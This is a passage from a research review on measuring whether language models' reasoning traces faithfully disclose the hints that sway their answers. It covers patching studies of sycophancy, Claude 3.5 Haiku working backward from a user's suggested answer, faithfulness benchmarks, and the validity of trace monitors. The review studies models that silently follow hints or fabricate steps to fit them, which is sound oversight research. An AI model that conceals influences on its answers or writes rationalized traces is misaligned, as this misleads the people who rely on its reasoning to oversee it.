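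Even a precise correlation wouldn't settle whether the measures agree, because they capture different things. A hint could act through the same compact site in two models, one that always mentions hints and one that never does. Both measures would be right in both models, but verbalization would not vary with restoration in either.

### Compact sites when models answer directly

Patching has located hint effects in models that answer without a reasoning trace. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on MMLU questions about science and medicine. The user said they believed a wrong option was correct, and the researchers prefilled the start of the model's reply so that its next token was the answer letter. They used only questions on which the user's opinion changed a correct answer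 to a wrong one, and chose the wrong option with the strongest effect. Their score has the same formula as *R*, but this selection makes the denominator always positive and seldom small.

In Llama-3.1-8B, patching the last token of the prompt begins to restore the correct answer around layer 12, although the answer can't be read from that token until layer 17. Between those layers, the model seems to represent the user's opinion but not yet an answer. Chen and colleagues traced the opinion to a few attention heads, components that move information from one token to another. Switching off a small set of these heads removed most of the agreement with the user and barely affected accuracy on questions that included no opinion. In the other two models, more heads carried the opinion.

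They also controlled for heads that matter to any answer. In a run without an opinion, they swapped the letters of the correct option and a wrong one, so that the correct letter changed for a legitimate reason. Patching the late heads restored the original letter both in this run and in the run with the opinion, and the sizes of the two effects were closely correlated (0.85). For the early heads the correlation was only 0.26, so their effect is mostly specific to the opinion. Li and colleagues' matched controls serve a similar purpose, but in those controls the hint is present and fails, which produces the small denominators.

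The location depends on the cue. Eight of the ten most important early heads were the same when the opinion described the wrong option without using its words or letter, compared with four when the user only asked "Are you sure?" Several of the heads specific to that question encode the original correct answer, and Chen and colleagues infer that these heads suppress it.

These findings may not carry over to models that reason in writing. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026), a study of abstract reasoning in models that take images as input, found that switching off three attention heads of Gemma-4-26B reduced the accuracy of its direct answers to chance. With the same heads off, the model was right 100% of the time when it wrote a trace first. The experiment involved no hints, but it shows that a compact site for direct answers can become unnecessary once the model reasons in text. This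 is one plausible reason Li and colleagues found no such site, and the weaknesses of their score are another.

### A suggestion that few responses mention

In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) looked for a hint's effect throughout the response. They gave Gemma-4-E4B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B stories of personal conflicts and asked whether each story's author was in the wrong. In half of the prompts, the user added, "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think." The hint lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% for Gemma and from 72.3% to 62.5% for DeepSeek. A keyword search followed by manual checks found explicit acknowledgment of the hint in 4 of 500 Gemma responses and 113 of 500 DeepSeek responses. The search would miss acknowledgments that used none of its keywords, so the true counts may be higher.

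Two sampled responses can differ in many ways, so Im and colleagues hold the response fixed. They feed the same text to the model under both prompts and compare the next-token probabilities at every position. Then they train a small module to edit the activations at a middle layer so that the predictions under one prompt match those under the other. They use an attribution method called integrated gradients to divide the improvement in the match among the edited tokens. This method scales the edits up from zero in steps and sums each edit's contribution along the way.

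High scores were concentrated on the words of the question and on filler such as line breaks, indentation and punctuation. Words that might seem important to the reasoning, like "Analyze" and "answer", weren't prominent. To check that this wasn't a quirk of the trained module, Im and colleagues patched the original model's activations at the same kinds of token. Patching both the question and the filler removed 16.2% of the difference between the two prompts' predictions in Gemma and 19.3% in DeepSeek. This kind of patching removed roughly 2 to 8 times as much of the difference as patching the same number of random tokens, depending on the model and the set of tokens.

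Patching can trace part of the effect of a mostly unmentioned suggestion to particular tokens, but more than 80% of the effect remains after the patch. The percentages measure changes in wording as well as in the verdict. In one example, the patch made Gemma more likely to write that it would "determine" rather than "choose" whether the author was in the wrong. Because the response is fixed, the method misses any influence that builds up through the model's own words, which is part of what Zaman and Srivastava measure as an indirect effect. The recovery figures are averages over responses, so they can't show whether the suggestion acts differently when the response acknowledges it.

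### One hinted calculation followed back to the hint

In a case study from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic follow a hint to a single step of a trace. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, a problem that involves multiplying cos(23423) by 5. The user claims to have worked it out by hand and got 4. The model can't compute this cosine directly, but its trace gives the value as 0.8, which makes 4 when multiplied by 5.

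The model could have gotten 0.8 from the hint or by computing the cosine, because the true value, with the angle in radians, is about 0.755, which rounds to 0.8. To find out which, Lindsey and colleagues built an attribution graph, a diagram of the internal features that contributed to the next token and their influence on one another. To get readable features, they trained a replacement model that approximates the original's computation with 30 million features, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts. In this graph, features for the user's 4 and for the coming multiplication by 5 feed into features for dividing by 5, and those lead to 0.8. The model appears to have worked backward from the hint.

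The graph describes the replacement model, so they tested its findings on Claude itself. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the output away from 0.8. When they varied the user's answer, the trace consistently ended at the number the user gave. When asked for the square root of 0.64, which it can solve, Claude kept its correct answer whatever the user suggested.

This evidence links the content of the hint to the content of a particular step, and shows why the trace contains that number. The group averages reported by Li and colleagues could not do this. Averaging can even hide effects that are strong in every case. Suppose a hint acts through one site on each question, patching that site restores the answer completely, and each of ten sites plays this role for a tenth of the questions. The average *R* at each of these sites is then 0.1.

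Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, found a similar contrast in models that answer medical questions directly. For each question, they measured how a physician's hint changed the last token's activations at one late layer, then added that change to the run without the hint. This reproduced 63% to 82% of the flips. Adding the average change across all questions reproduced at most 7%, no better than a random vector. They conclude that the signal is tied to the content of the question. A possible simpler explanation is that the hints point to different letters, so averaging "choose B" with "choose C" could cancel both. Averaging separately for each hinted letter would show which explanation is right.

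A single example can't show how common a mechanism is or whether it is specific to hint-driven answers. Lindsey and colleagues chose the cosine problem because it worked, and they say that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. They also had a clear guess about what they would find. The graph also doesn't explain why the model attended to the user's answer, because the method takes the attention patterns as given. Group comparisons with controls and held-out cases are better for measuring frequency and specificity, provided the score works equally well in both groups.

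Shen and colleagues try to apply attribution graphs to many traces with their circuit-guided detector. To limit computation, it analyzes only a few tokens in each sentence, favoring those where the model was uncertain and where a different token would have changed what followed. Every trace gets a score, but unlike Lindsey and colleagues, they don't verify each graph with interventions and a varied hint, so the score doesn't show which influence the trace left out.

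### Reporting each link separately

Li and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 as a monitor. They gave it the question, the trace, the final answer and the correct answer, and it classified each case by whether a hint had influenced the model. It was right on all 22 cases, 11 changed and 11 controls. But every changed case ended at the hinted wrong option and every control at the correct one, so the set contains no mistakes that the model made on its own. A rule that looks only at the final answer and attributes every wrong one to a hint would therefore also get all 22 right.

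The monitor's success therefore doesn't show that the traces are faithful, or even useful. A monitor can also fail because the task is too hard for it, whether or not the trace is faithful. In a second study, about security flaws in code, probes could detect from the activations whether a trace identified a vulnerability, though a classifier that read only the text did about as well. Removing the probe's direction from the activations changed 15 of 59 verdicts, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions, which is some evidence that the model uses that direction. Yet a jury of language models that had the reference answer graded only 42% of DeepSeek-14B's analyses correctly, below the 53% it would have scored by calling every analysis correct.

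Li and colleagues propose that researchers attach a "licensing statement" to any claim about overseeing a model through its traces. The statement names the property claimed and the material examined, and rates each link in the evidence as supported, unsupported or assumed. They illustrate it with a university that wants to audit a tutoring assistant for deference to authority:

| Link | Rating | Basis |
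|---|---|---|
| From the model's computation to the trace | Unsupported | 73% of traces mention the cue, but patching didn't show that the mentions reflect the computation |
| From the trace to the answer | Assumed | Not tested |
| From the trace and answer to the monitor | Supported | 22 of 22 cases correct |

On this evidence, the university can use the monitor to flag influenced answers in similar cases. It can treat the answers as based on the stated reasoning only if someone tests that link. The evidence does not justify showing students the traces as an account of how the assistant reached its answers.

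The format would prevent the common mistake of citing a monitor's accuracy as evidence of faithfulness. But it combines the trace and the answer in one link, although the answer alone was enough for a perfect score. Macar and colleagues have also already provided some evidence for the link from trace to answer. Their transplants used the same model and the same kind of hint, and the pasted text shifted the answers.

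The ratings also give researchers a reason not to test a link. Li and colleagues rate a link "unsupported" if its test was inconclusive, which blocks any conclusion that needs the link. They rate an untested link "assumed", which allows a conditional conclusion. A researcher who runs a small, noisy patching study could therefore end up with a weaker claim than one who runs none. A separate rating for inconclusive tests would fix this, and the link from computation to trace in Li and colleagues' example should probably have it.

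## Faithfulness metrics tested where the computation is known

When verbalization and patching disagree about a trace, as in Li and colleagues' comparison, there is no independent evidence of what the model computed. Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026), in *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, built BonaFide, a benchmark that supplies this evidence for 3,066 labeled traces from ten models on 13 tasks. Most of the faithfulness metrics they tested performed close to chance.

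Researchers have rarely been able to check faithfulness metrics against a known computation. According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, most papers that propose a metric report only its scores or compare it with earlier metrics. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* uses verbalization labels as an outside criterion, checking whether its metrics rank models in the same order, but verbalization is itself one of the disputed measures. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) measures how far metrics agree and explicitly does not claim that they are valid, because no ground truth exists for the underlying reasoning. Human labels don't provide that ground truth, since Shen and colleagues' annotators could judge only from the text.

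### A task whose answer reveals the computation

The answer to a multiple-choice question shows little about how the model reached it. A model can answer (B) on the temple-mound question because it followed the professor, held a false belief about the Hohokam, or guessed. BonaFide instead uses tasks whose outputs show which intermediate computations must have produced them.

Here is an invented task that works on this principle. The prompt contains two long lists in random order. One pairs Australian cities with animals, such as Canberra with the heron, Sydney with the otter and Perth with the badger. The other gives each animal a random three-digit code, such as 417 for the heron, 862 for the otter and 305 for the badger. The model has to find the code for the capital of Australia.

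The correct answer is 417. If the model answers 862, it almost certainly took Sydney for the capital, which is a common mistake. It could also have misread one of the lists, but a misreading could land on any entry and would rarely hit the one that belongs to Sydney. The output therefore shows which city and which animal the model used, and we can compare them with the ones in the trace:

| City and animal in the trace | Final code | City step | Animal step |
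|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney, otter | 862 | Faithful | Faithful |
| Canberra, heron | 862 | Unfaithful | Unfaithful |
| Canberra, otter | 862 | Unfaithful | Faithful |
| Sydney, otter | 417 | Unfaithful | Unfaithful |

A simple rule is to call a whole trace faithful only if every step is. Under this rule, the trace in the top row is faithful despite its wrong answer, and the one in the bottom row is unfaithful despite its right answer. Unlike the human labels, this rule separates faithfulness from correctness. A program can assign all the labels by comparing stated values with required ones. BonaFide's pipeline also labels both steps and whole traces automatically.

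These labels describe the content of the trace. If the model had found 417 before it wrote "Canberra" and "heron", the trace would still be labeled faithful, but a metric that measures dependence would correctly give it a low score. Gur-Arieh and colleagues treat a step's importance as separate from its faithfulness. Some metrics may therefore fail on their benchmark because they measure importance well.

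### Near chance, and biased toward one verdict

The best metric for whole traces has an AUROC of 0.70. A different metric is best for single steps, with an AUROC of 0.59. Neither result holds in the other setting, and both metrics need a prohibitive amount of computation.

These figures are too low for judging individual traces. If the scores of faithful and unfaithful traces are both roughly bell-shaped with the same spread, a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the faithful traces would correctly flag about 29% of the unfaithful ones at an AUROC of 0.70. For steps, where the AUROC is 0.59, a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the faithful steps would correctly flag about 17% of the unfaithful ones.

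Most metrics are also strongly biased toward one verdict, so the percentages they produce are hard to interpret. Suppose 70% of a model's traces are faithful. A metric that labels 90% of traces unfaithful, regardless of their true status, would give a figure of 10% faithful, and one with the opposite bias would give 90%. If the filler and unlearning tests are biased in this way, we can't determine from the pass rates Zaman and Srivastava found for hinted traces how many of those traces are faithful.

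Performance also gets worse on longer traces, which matters because reasoning models write long ones. Two likely reasons are the accidental passes of the unlearning test and the averaging in the step-removal score.

Researchers still use such metrics to decide whether a training method works. *CASE* (2026), published two months after BonaFide, evaluates its models on 500 questions with filler tokens, early answering and two other measures. A model could improve on the filler test by relying more on its text, without describing its reasoning more truthfully. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) proposes a newer metric, which removes the concepts that are active in the model both when it answers directly and when it reasons, then measures how far the probability of the answer falls. A large drop is good evidence that the shared concepts support the answer, but the trace could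 still leave out another influence.

### Explanations made faithful by editing the model

An earlier benchmark controls the model's knowledge instead of the task. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) make two edited versions of a model that should give the same answer for different reasons. For example, if one version is edited to treat Rihanna as a researcher and the other to treat her as a lawyer, both should answer no when asked whether she is a singer. For the first version, the explanation "Rihanna is a researcher, not singer" is faithful, and "Rihanna is a lawyer, not singer" is not.

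The benchmark scores a metric by how often it prefers the faithful explanation. This quantity, called diagnosticity, comes from *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022), which deals with scores for the importance of input words. If *F* is the metric, *ε* the faithful explanation and *ε′* the unfaithful one, each pair contributes

$$d = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } F(\varepsilon) > F(\varepsilon') \\ 0.5 & \text{if } F(\varepsilon) = F(\varepsilon') \\ 0 & \text{if } F(\varepsilon) < F(\varepsilon') \end{cases}$$

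and the diagnosticity is the average of *d*. Guessing gives 0.5, as with AUROC. But AUROC also compares traces from different questions, whereas diagnosticity compares two explanations of one answer to one question, so the difficulty of the question can't separate them.

In the main experiment, Zaman and Srivastava make each edit by putting a "new fact" at the top of the prompt, and they supply explanations worded to match the edits. They use continuous versions of the metrics, which measure how much the probability of the answer falls. Early answering cuts the explanation short, and adding mistakes replaces a word with its opposite. Paraphrasing rewords the text and counts a stable answer as faithful. CC-SHAP compares the input words that contribute to the answer with those that contribute to the explanation. The table gives the diagnosticity for Qwen-2.5-7B and then Gemma-2-9B. It omits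 an analogy task because the edits mostly failed there, and Zaman and Srivastava call those results unreliable.

| Metric | Fact checking | Object counting | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | 0.828 / 0.893 | 0.630 / 0.843 | 0.682 / 0.585 |
| Early answering | 0.756 / 0.838 | 0.566 / 0.724 | 0.468 / 0.435 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.534 / 0.427 | 0.614 / 0.579 | 0.542 / 0.402 |
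| Paraphrasing | 0.556 / 0.525 | 0.425 / 0.385 | 0.448 / 0.525 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.442 / 0.488 |

Filler tokens is the only metric that significantly beats chance on every task with both models. The paper's first preprint had concluded that all the metrics often fail to beat a random baseline. It counted ties as failures instead of giving them half credit, which greatly lowers the scores of metrics with a yes-or-no result. For Qwen on fact checking, the yes-or-no version of filler tokens scored 0.008 in the preprint and 0.500 in the published paper, so it must have tied on about 98% of the pairs. The tie rule can't fully explain why Gemma's continuous score on fact checking rose from 0.280 to 0.893, because half credit for ties could have raised it to 0.64 at most. The published version mentions that using signed instead of absolute changes in probability has a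 large effect on the results, which may account for the rest.

### Why filler tokens came out ahead

The filler test compares the probability of the answer after the explanation with its probability after dots that replace the explanation. If the replacement is a single ellipsis, the text with the dots is identical for both members of a pair. If both explanations also lead to the same answer, the probability after the dots cancels, and the comparison depends only on which explanation leaves the model more confident. The main experiment replaces each character with three dots, so the cancellation is only approximate there, but the single ellipsis performed as well or better.

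When the prompt contains the new fact, the faithful explanation repeats it and the unfaithful one contradicts it. A contradiction may well make a model less confident. The high scores could therefore come from detecting a conflict between the explanation and the prompt, which is easier than detecting a false account of the model's own reasoning.

Zaman and Srivastava varied the setup for Qwen, and the advantage of filler tokens often disappeared:

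| Setup | Fact checking | Object counting | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact in the prompt, supplied explanations | 0.828 | 0.630 | 0.682 |
| Fact edited into the parameters | 0.498 | 0.496 | Not tested |
| Explanations written by the model | 0.485 | 0.528 | 0.507 |
| Instruction-tuned, 7B | 0.578 | 0.663 | 0.640 |
| Instruction-tuned, 32B | 0.692 | 0.942 | 0.500 |
| Instruction-tuned, 72B | 0.538 | 0.903 | 0.678 |

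Editing the parameters removes the fact from the prompt, so the supplied explanations no longer contradict the prompt. For fact checking, the drop may only mean that the edits failed, because this editing method worked much worse on that task. On object counting, however, it worked better than the prompt, and filler tokens still fell to chance. It also worked better on the analogy task, but filler tokens scored 0.768 there, so contradiction with the prompt can't be the whole explanation.

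The results for model-written explanations are also ambiguous. On analogies and object counting, these explanations often didn't mention the edited fact, and even a perfect metric can't distinguish two explanations that don't differ in the relevant way. Zaman and Srivastava report no significant difference between supplied and model-written explanations. But on fact checking, the filler score beat guessing only for supplied explanations, and model-written ones are the kind people would want to use the metric on.

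The filler test may also be less accurate for newer models. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, found that many recent models do better on math problems when given meaningless filler text before they answer. For Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy without a trace rose from 45% to 51%. If filler helps such a model work out the answer again, the test will understate how much the model normally depends on its trace. The benchmark's models date from 2024, and using a single ellipsis as filler should largely avoid the problem.

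### From false steps to omitted cues

Both benchmarks test whether the reasons in an explanation are the ones the model used, but an unverbalized flip can pass. Suppose we add a sentence to the invented task saying that a Stanford professor thinks the capital of Australia is Perth. The model never answered 305 in 100 runs without this sentence, but now it writes that the capital is Perth, that Perth's animal is the badger, and that the code is 305. The output confirms every step, so each step and the whole trace are labeled "faithful". But the trace doesn't mention the professor, who is the reason the model chose Perth.

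A metric that reproduced the step labels perfectly would accept this trace, while a flip test would flag it. The flip test can't detect the trace in which the model writes "heron" but gives the otter's code, because no hint is involved. A metric's score on BonaFide is therefore not a reliable guide to whether it detects hints. Zaman and Srivastava's benchmark can't grade flip tests, because it needs metrics that score a supplied explanation, whereas a flip test changes the prompt and has the model write a new one.

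A more basic limitation is that the yes-or-no version of the filler test can't distinguish a trace that credits a hint from one that doesn't. The open and silent traces for the temple-mound question both end in (B), and replacing either with an ellipsis leaves the same text, including the professor's hint, so both traces must get the same score. The test can still show whether the model needed a trace to answer (B).

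A benchmark for omitted cues needs tasks in which the output shows whether the model used the cue. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, came close to this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It replaced multiple-choice questions with hard math problems whose answers are integers, kept those that the model got wrong in all ten attempts, and then gave the model a clue to the answer. One clue is a note in a code repository that gives the expected answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4002. The phrase has 54 characters, so the answer is 4056. A model that then gets the problem right has almost certainly used the clue.

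Ten failures are much better evidence than the single failure behind the hint-induced traces in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, but they aren't proof. A problem that the model solves one time in ten would still pass the filter 35% of the time. However, METR also restricted its analysis of the Claude models to clues that those models used at least 95% of the time. By the earlier bound, the clue would then account for at least (0.95 − 0.10) / 0.95, or 89%, of the correct answers even on such a problem.

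The label would be more reliable still if the hint pointed to a wrong answer. In the invented task, the professor could endorse 593, a code that appears in neither list. If the model answers 593, the answer came from the professor, and readers can check the trace for an acknowledgment of this. Endorsing 862 would spoil the test, because the model might have reached that code through its own mistake about Sydney.

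The benchmark also needs cases in which the hint is present but the model doesn't follow it, such as a run that ends at 417 despite the professor's hint. For its cases without clue use, METR used prompts that contained no clue. That works for a monitor that never sees the prompt, but a probe could separate the two groups just by detecting whether the prompt contains a clue.

Such a benchmark would mostly contain cases where the model either adopts the hinted answer or doesn't. The gradual influence that Macar and colleagues describe, in which a hint makes one plausible option somewhat more likely, would produce no distinctive output. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to weigh the attributes of the options in a decision by set amounts, and the weights inferred from the models' choices correlated with the targets at 0.84 and 0.87. One could similarly plant an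 influence of known size by training a model to give a professor's opinion a fixed weight, then check whether its traces report it. The experimenter would know how strongly the opinion counts on average, but not which individual answers it changed.

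## What a valid measure needs and how to test agreement

METR's math problems come close to providing cases with a known cause, but for most unverbalized flips nobody knows what effect the hint had. Psychologists have the same difficulty with traits such as honesty, which they can't observe directly. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) say a test should agree with tests that measure the same trait by different methods (convergent validity) and shouldn't agree too closely with tests of other traits (discriminant validity). Researchers can apply both checks to measures of hint influence, once each measure meets some simpler requirements.

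### Saying what the score is about

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, criticize researchers for often confusing how convincing an explanation is with how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. They ask researchers to state which of the two they evaluate. Researchers who measure hint influence should also state what they evaluate, because a measure of whether an answer depends on a hint doesn't test whether the model discloses the hint, and so can't be wrong about it. Li and colleagues' licensing statement includes a place for this.

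"Disclosure" also needs a precise definition. In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) gave OLMo-3-32B questions with a block of metadata that contained a wrong answer as a hint. Of the hint-following traces that their judge labeled as concealing the hint, 76% still mentioned the metadata, often by citing another field, such as a success rate. A researcher who counted any mention of the metadata as disclosure would classify most of these traces as disclosing the hint.

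One can test a definition on constructed traces before collecting any data. One trace could credit the professor for the answer, another could mention the professor but present the answer as independently derived, and a third could leave the professor out. If two readers apply the definition to these traces and disagree, the definition is still too vague.

Jacovi and Goldberg say that human judgment should not be used to evaluate faithfulness, because people who could judge it would already understand the model. This is a good objection to human labels of dependence, but readers can judge from the text whether a trace credits the professor. Jacovi and Goldberg also prefer degrees of faithfulness to a yes-or-no verdict, since every explanation simplifies and will be wrong for some inputs. A graded measure also suits hints that make an answer only somewhat more likely.

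### Repeatability and the limit it sets on agreement

A measure that gives different results on the same item can't agree well with anything else. Campbell and Fiske call agreement between very similar methods reliability, and agreement between very different methods validity. For example, *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) compares three ways of scoring the change an intervention produces. The scores correlate at 0.67 or more for every intervention, so the choice of formula matters little, but a fault in the intervention itself could affect all three.

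Repeating each measure shows how consistent it is. For a judge, this means labeling the same traces again or using another judge, and Young recommends at least two classifiers as standard practice. For a flip test, it means new runs with and without the hint. Results from a single pair of runs are often inconsistent. Suppose a hint produces a flip in 60% of paired runs on half of the questions and in 10% on the other half. Two rounds with one pair of runs per question would correlate at only 0.27. Averaging ten pairs per question in each round would raise the correlation to 0.79.

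Low reliability limits how well two measures can agree. If their errors are independent, the expected correlation between measures A and B is

$$r_{AB} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_A\,\rho_B}$$

where *ρ* is a measure's reliability and *r*ₜᵣᵤₑ is the correlation between the two quantities without measurement error. If both measure exactly the same thing with reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, they can correlate at no more than √(0.6 × 0.5), or about 0.55.

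This changes how we should read an agreement figure. Suppose A and B label the same 200 traces:

| | B flags | B doesn't flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| A doesn't flag | 10 | 130 | 140 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

Measure A flags 60 of the 200 traces and measure B flags 40. They agree on 160 traces, or 80%, but 130 of these are traces that neither flags. Unrelated measures with the same totals would agree on about 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 62%, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) = 0.47, with a 95% interval from about 0.33 to 0.62. Of the 70 traces that at least one measure flags, both flag only 30, or 43%. Because the totals differ, kappa could be at most 0.74, even if A flagged all 40 of B's traces.

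The correlation between these labels is 0.49. If the reliabilities are 0.6 and 0.5, dividing the correlation by its limit of 0.55 gives 0.90, so the measures detect nearly the same thing and mostly disagree because of noise. If both reliabilities are 0.95, the corrected correlation is only 0.52, and much of the disagreement is real. Kappa alone can't distinguish these cases. The correction is rough for yes-or-no labels because the correlation is also limited when the measures give different numbers of yes labels, so continuous scores are better where they exist.

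The same problem affects claims that two measures are unrelated. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compares two scores. One is how often a model commits to its answer by the middle of the trace, and the other is how closely that commitment matches the point where the trace arrives at the answer. Across 56 combinations of model and benchmark, the correlation is 0.048, and the paper concludes that the scores capture essentially separate information. That's plausible given how the scores are defined, but noise in either one could also produce a correlation near zero, and 56 data points don't rule out a true correlation of 0.3.

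Errors that both measures share, such as a chance result in an unhinted run they both use, raise the correlation between them. A corrected correlation well above 1 is a warning that this may have happened.

### Cues that should register and cues that should not

Two measures can also agree because both react to any change in the prompt. Placebo cues test for this. For example, if the prompt adds only that a professor has read the question, a valid measure should give about the same score as it would with no cue. Measures of internal computation need a similar control. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, removing the features that a direct answer shares with the reasoning lowers the probability of the answer, but removing an equal number of random features barely changes it.

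A valid measure also has to change in the right direction when a cue has influenced the model. All the metrics in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* significantly separated two models whose order was known from verbalization labels, but one metric reversed that order. Researchers should therefore write down the expected direction before they run the test.

Finding a cue that has certainly influenced a model is difficult, but hints that require written computation are a candidate. In 2025, Scott Emmons and colleagues argued that a model can follow a sufficiently complicated hint only by working it out in the trace, where a monitor can see it. They tested only Gemini models, but in October 2026 Dhoot and colleagues repeated the experiment on eleven models from six families.

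The simple hint gives a wrong option in the metadata. The computation hint gives a rule that leads to a wrong option, such as "(X + D) mod 4" with the letters numbered from A = 0. X is 23 and D is 3, so their sum is 26. Dividing 26 by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, which stands for option C. Each model received 60 GPQA questions that it had answered correctly in at least two of four attempts without a hint. A model that can't answer a question may take any suggestion, or reach the hinted option by accident.

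The main score is the rate at which a model follows the hint without disclosing it, minus the rate at which it chooses the same option without a hint. For simple hints, the score ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. For computation hints, it was close to zero for most models and 5 points for GPT-5.5 and Qwen3-32B. Qwen3.5-122B had the highest score, 17 points, but received a different kind of computation hint. Claude Opus 4.8 often followed computation hints but almost always disclosed them.

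When Dhoot and colleagues removed the filter for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model followed computation hints about twice as often, while its response to simple hints barely changed. Much of the unfiltered effect therefore seems to come from questions the model couldn't reliably answer. The filter is still loose, because a question that a model gets right half the time has a 69% chance of passing. Subtracting the no-hint rate corrects only the average, as does α.

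The comparison between the two types of hint also uses a different definition of disclosure for each. For simple hints, the judge counted a trace as disclosing the hint if it referred to the supplied answer or relied on it. For computation hints, the trace had to carry out the computation. A trace that works out the sum and then argues for option C on its merits would therefore count as disclosing the hint, even though it never credits it. For the closed models, the judge presumably received only provider summaries.

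Whether a model needs to write the computation down depends on the model. Dhoot and colleagues compared how accurately each model could work out the hint with and without a trace, using five types of hint at three levels of difficulty each. For products of large numbers, writing a trace raised Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy by at most 12 points, compared with 44 to 56 for GPT-5.5. These hints require only the remainder after division by 4, which depends on the last two digits of each number, so 4657 × 3286 is no harder than 57 × 86. That may be why most models' accuracy without a trace hardly changed with difficulty.

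For a positive control, researchers should keep only hints that the chosen model can't work out without a reasoning trace, and select runs in which it works out the hint and gives the wrong option the hint indicates. In these runs, the flip test should find a flip, and the probe should give a high score. Pasting the trace into a prompt without the hint should raise the rate of the hinted answer, though the model might give less weight to a trace that refers to a missing hint. Patching the tokens that state the result should lower the hinted option's probability.

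A model may need a trace to answer a hard question without needing it to process a particular cue. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) asked models for difficult medical diagnoses that they had less than a 1% chance of reaching without a trace. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct responses, and another clinical attribute influenced at least 24%, but the models almost never acknowledged either influence in their traces. Computation hints are a better control than hard questions because the model has to use the trace to process the hint itself.

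The influence here is visible in the text, so a measure could pass by recognizing arithmetic and still miss every case where the influence is unstated. Positive cases may also be scarce. If a model follows the hint on 10% of 60 questions, there are only six. Claude Opus 4.8 would supply more, but its weights aren't public.

### Independent labels and simple baselines

A probe trained on flip labels inherits some of the flip test's mistakes, so researchers should also score it against labels from another source, such as the positive controls. At a minimum, the labels should come from new runs on questions that were not in the probe's training data.

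The labels also shouldn't depend on whether the answer is right. Jacovi and Goldberg reject using correct answers as a standard for faithfulness, because a method should explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes. This matters for the human labels in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, because knowing only that an answer is wrong predicts them fairly well.

Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate a related mistake with an imaginary explanation system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it's wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because highlighted content words signal a correct answer, but they would learn nothing about the model's reasoning. A detector of hint influence can also succeed without capturing the model's reasoning, so it needs to beat baselines given only the question, only the final answer,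 or only the trace text.

In their study of security flaws, Li and colleagues also compared probes with text classifiers on analyses that DeepSeek-70B had written and the model only read. Relative to the classifiers, the probes did no better on the model's own traces than on DeepSeek-70B's analyses. Probes that detected the computation behind an answer would probably have a larger advantage on the model's own traces, so these probes may only have detected what the model was reading.

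### Agreement for the wrong reason

Even reliable measures with good controls can agree because they share a confounder. Campbell and Fiske's solution is to measure at least two traits with at least two methods and compare all the correlations. In one of their examples, from 1934, schoolchildren rated one another's courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive. The ratings of different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78, but ratings of each trait correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16 with a word-association test of the same trait. The association test's low reliability would still have allowed correlations of about 0.5. The ratings seem to have mostly reflected something common to all of them, such as a general impression of the child.

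For hints, the "traits" can be the influence of two different cues on the same question. Suppose we measure the influence of the professor hint and of the metadata tags with flip rates and with a probe, and find these invented correlations:

| Scores compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Professor by flip rate and professor by probe | 0.45 |
| Professor by flip rate and tags by probe | 0.42 |
| Professor by probe and tags by probe | 0.80 |

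The 0.45 is weaker support for the probe than its moderate size suggests, because the flip rate for the professor correlates almost as well with the probe's score for the tags. Most of the agreement therefore isn't specific to the professor. The 0.80 correlation between cues suggests that the probe mainly responds to something about the question, such as its difficulty. Difficult questions may be more open to both cues, so that correlation isn't an error in itself. The probe fails because its agreement with the flip test is hardly better for the same cue than for a different one.

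Campbell and Fiske observed that most published studies contained only a fragment of such a matrix, such as one trait and two methods. Comparisons of hint measures mostly have the same limitation, although tools for fuller comparisons exist. Marsh et al. extended the framework in 2025 with latent correlations, which estimate how traits are related after allowing for measurement error. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) uses the original matrix to compare personality questionnaires for language models. It also estimates the reliability of human ratings by randomly splitting each model's ratings in half, then corrects correlations for the ratings' limited reliability.

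### Text edits and patches on the same steps

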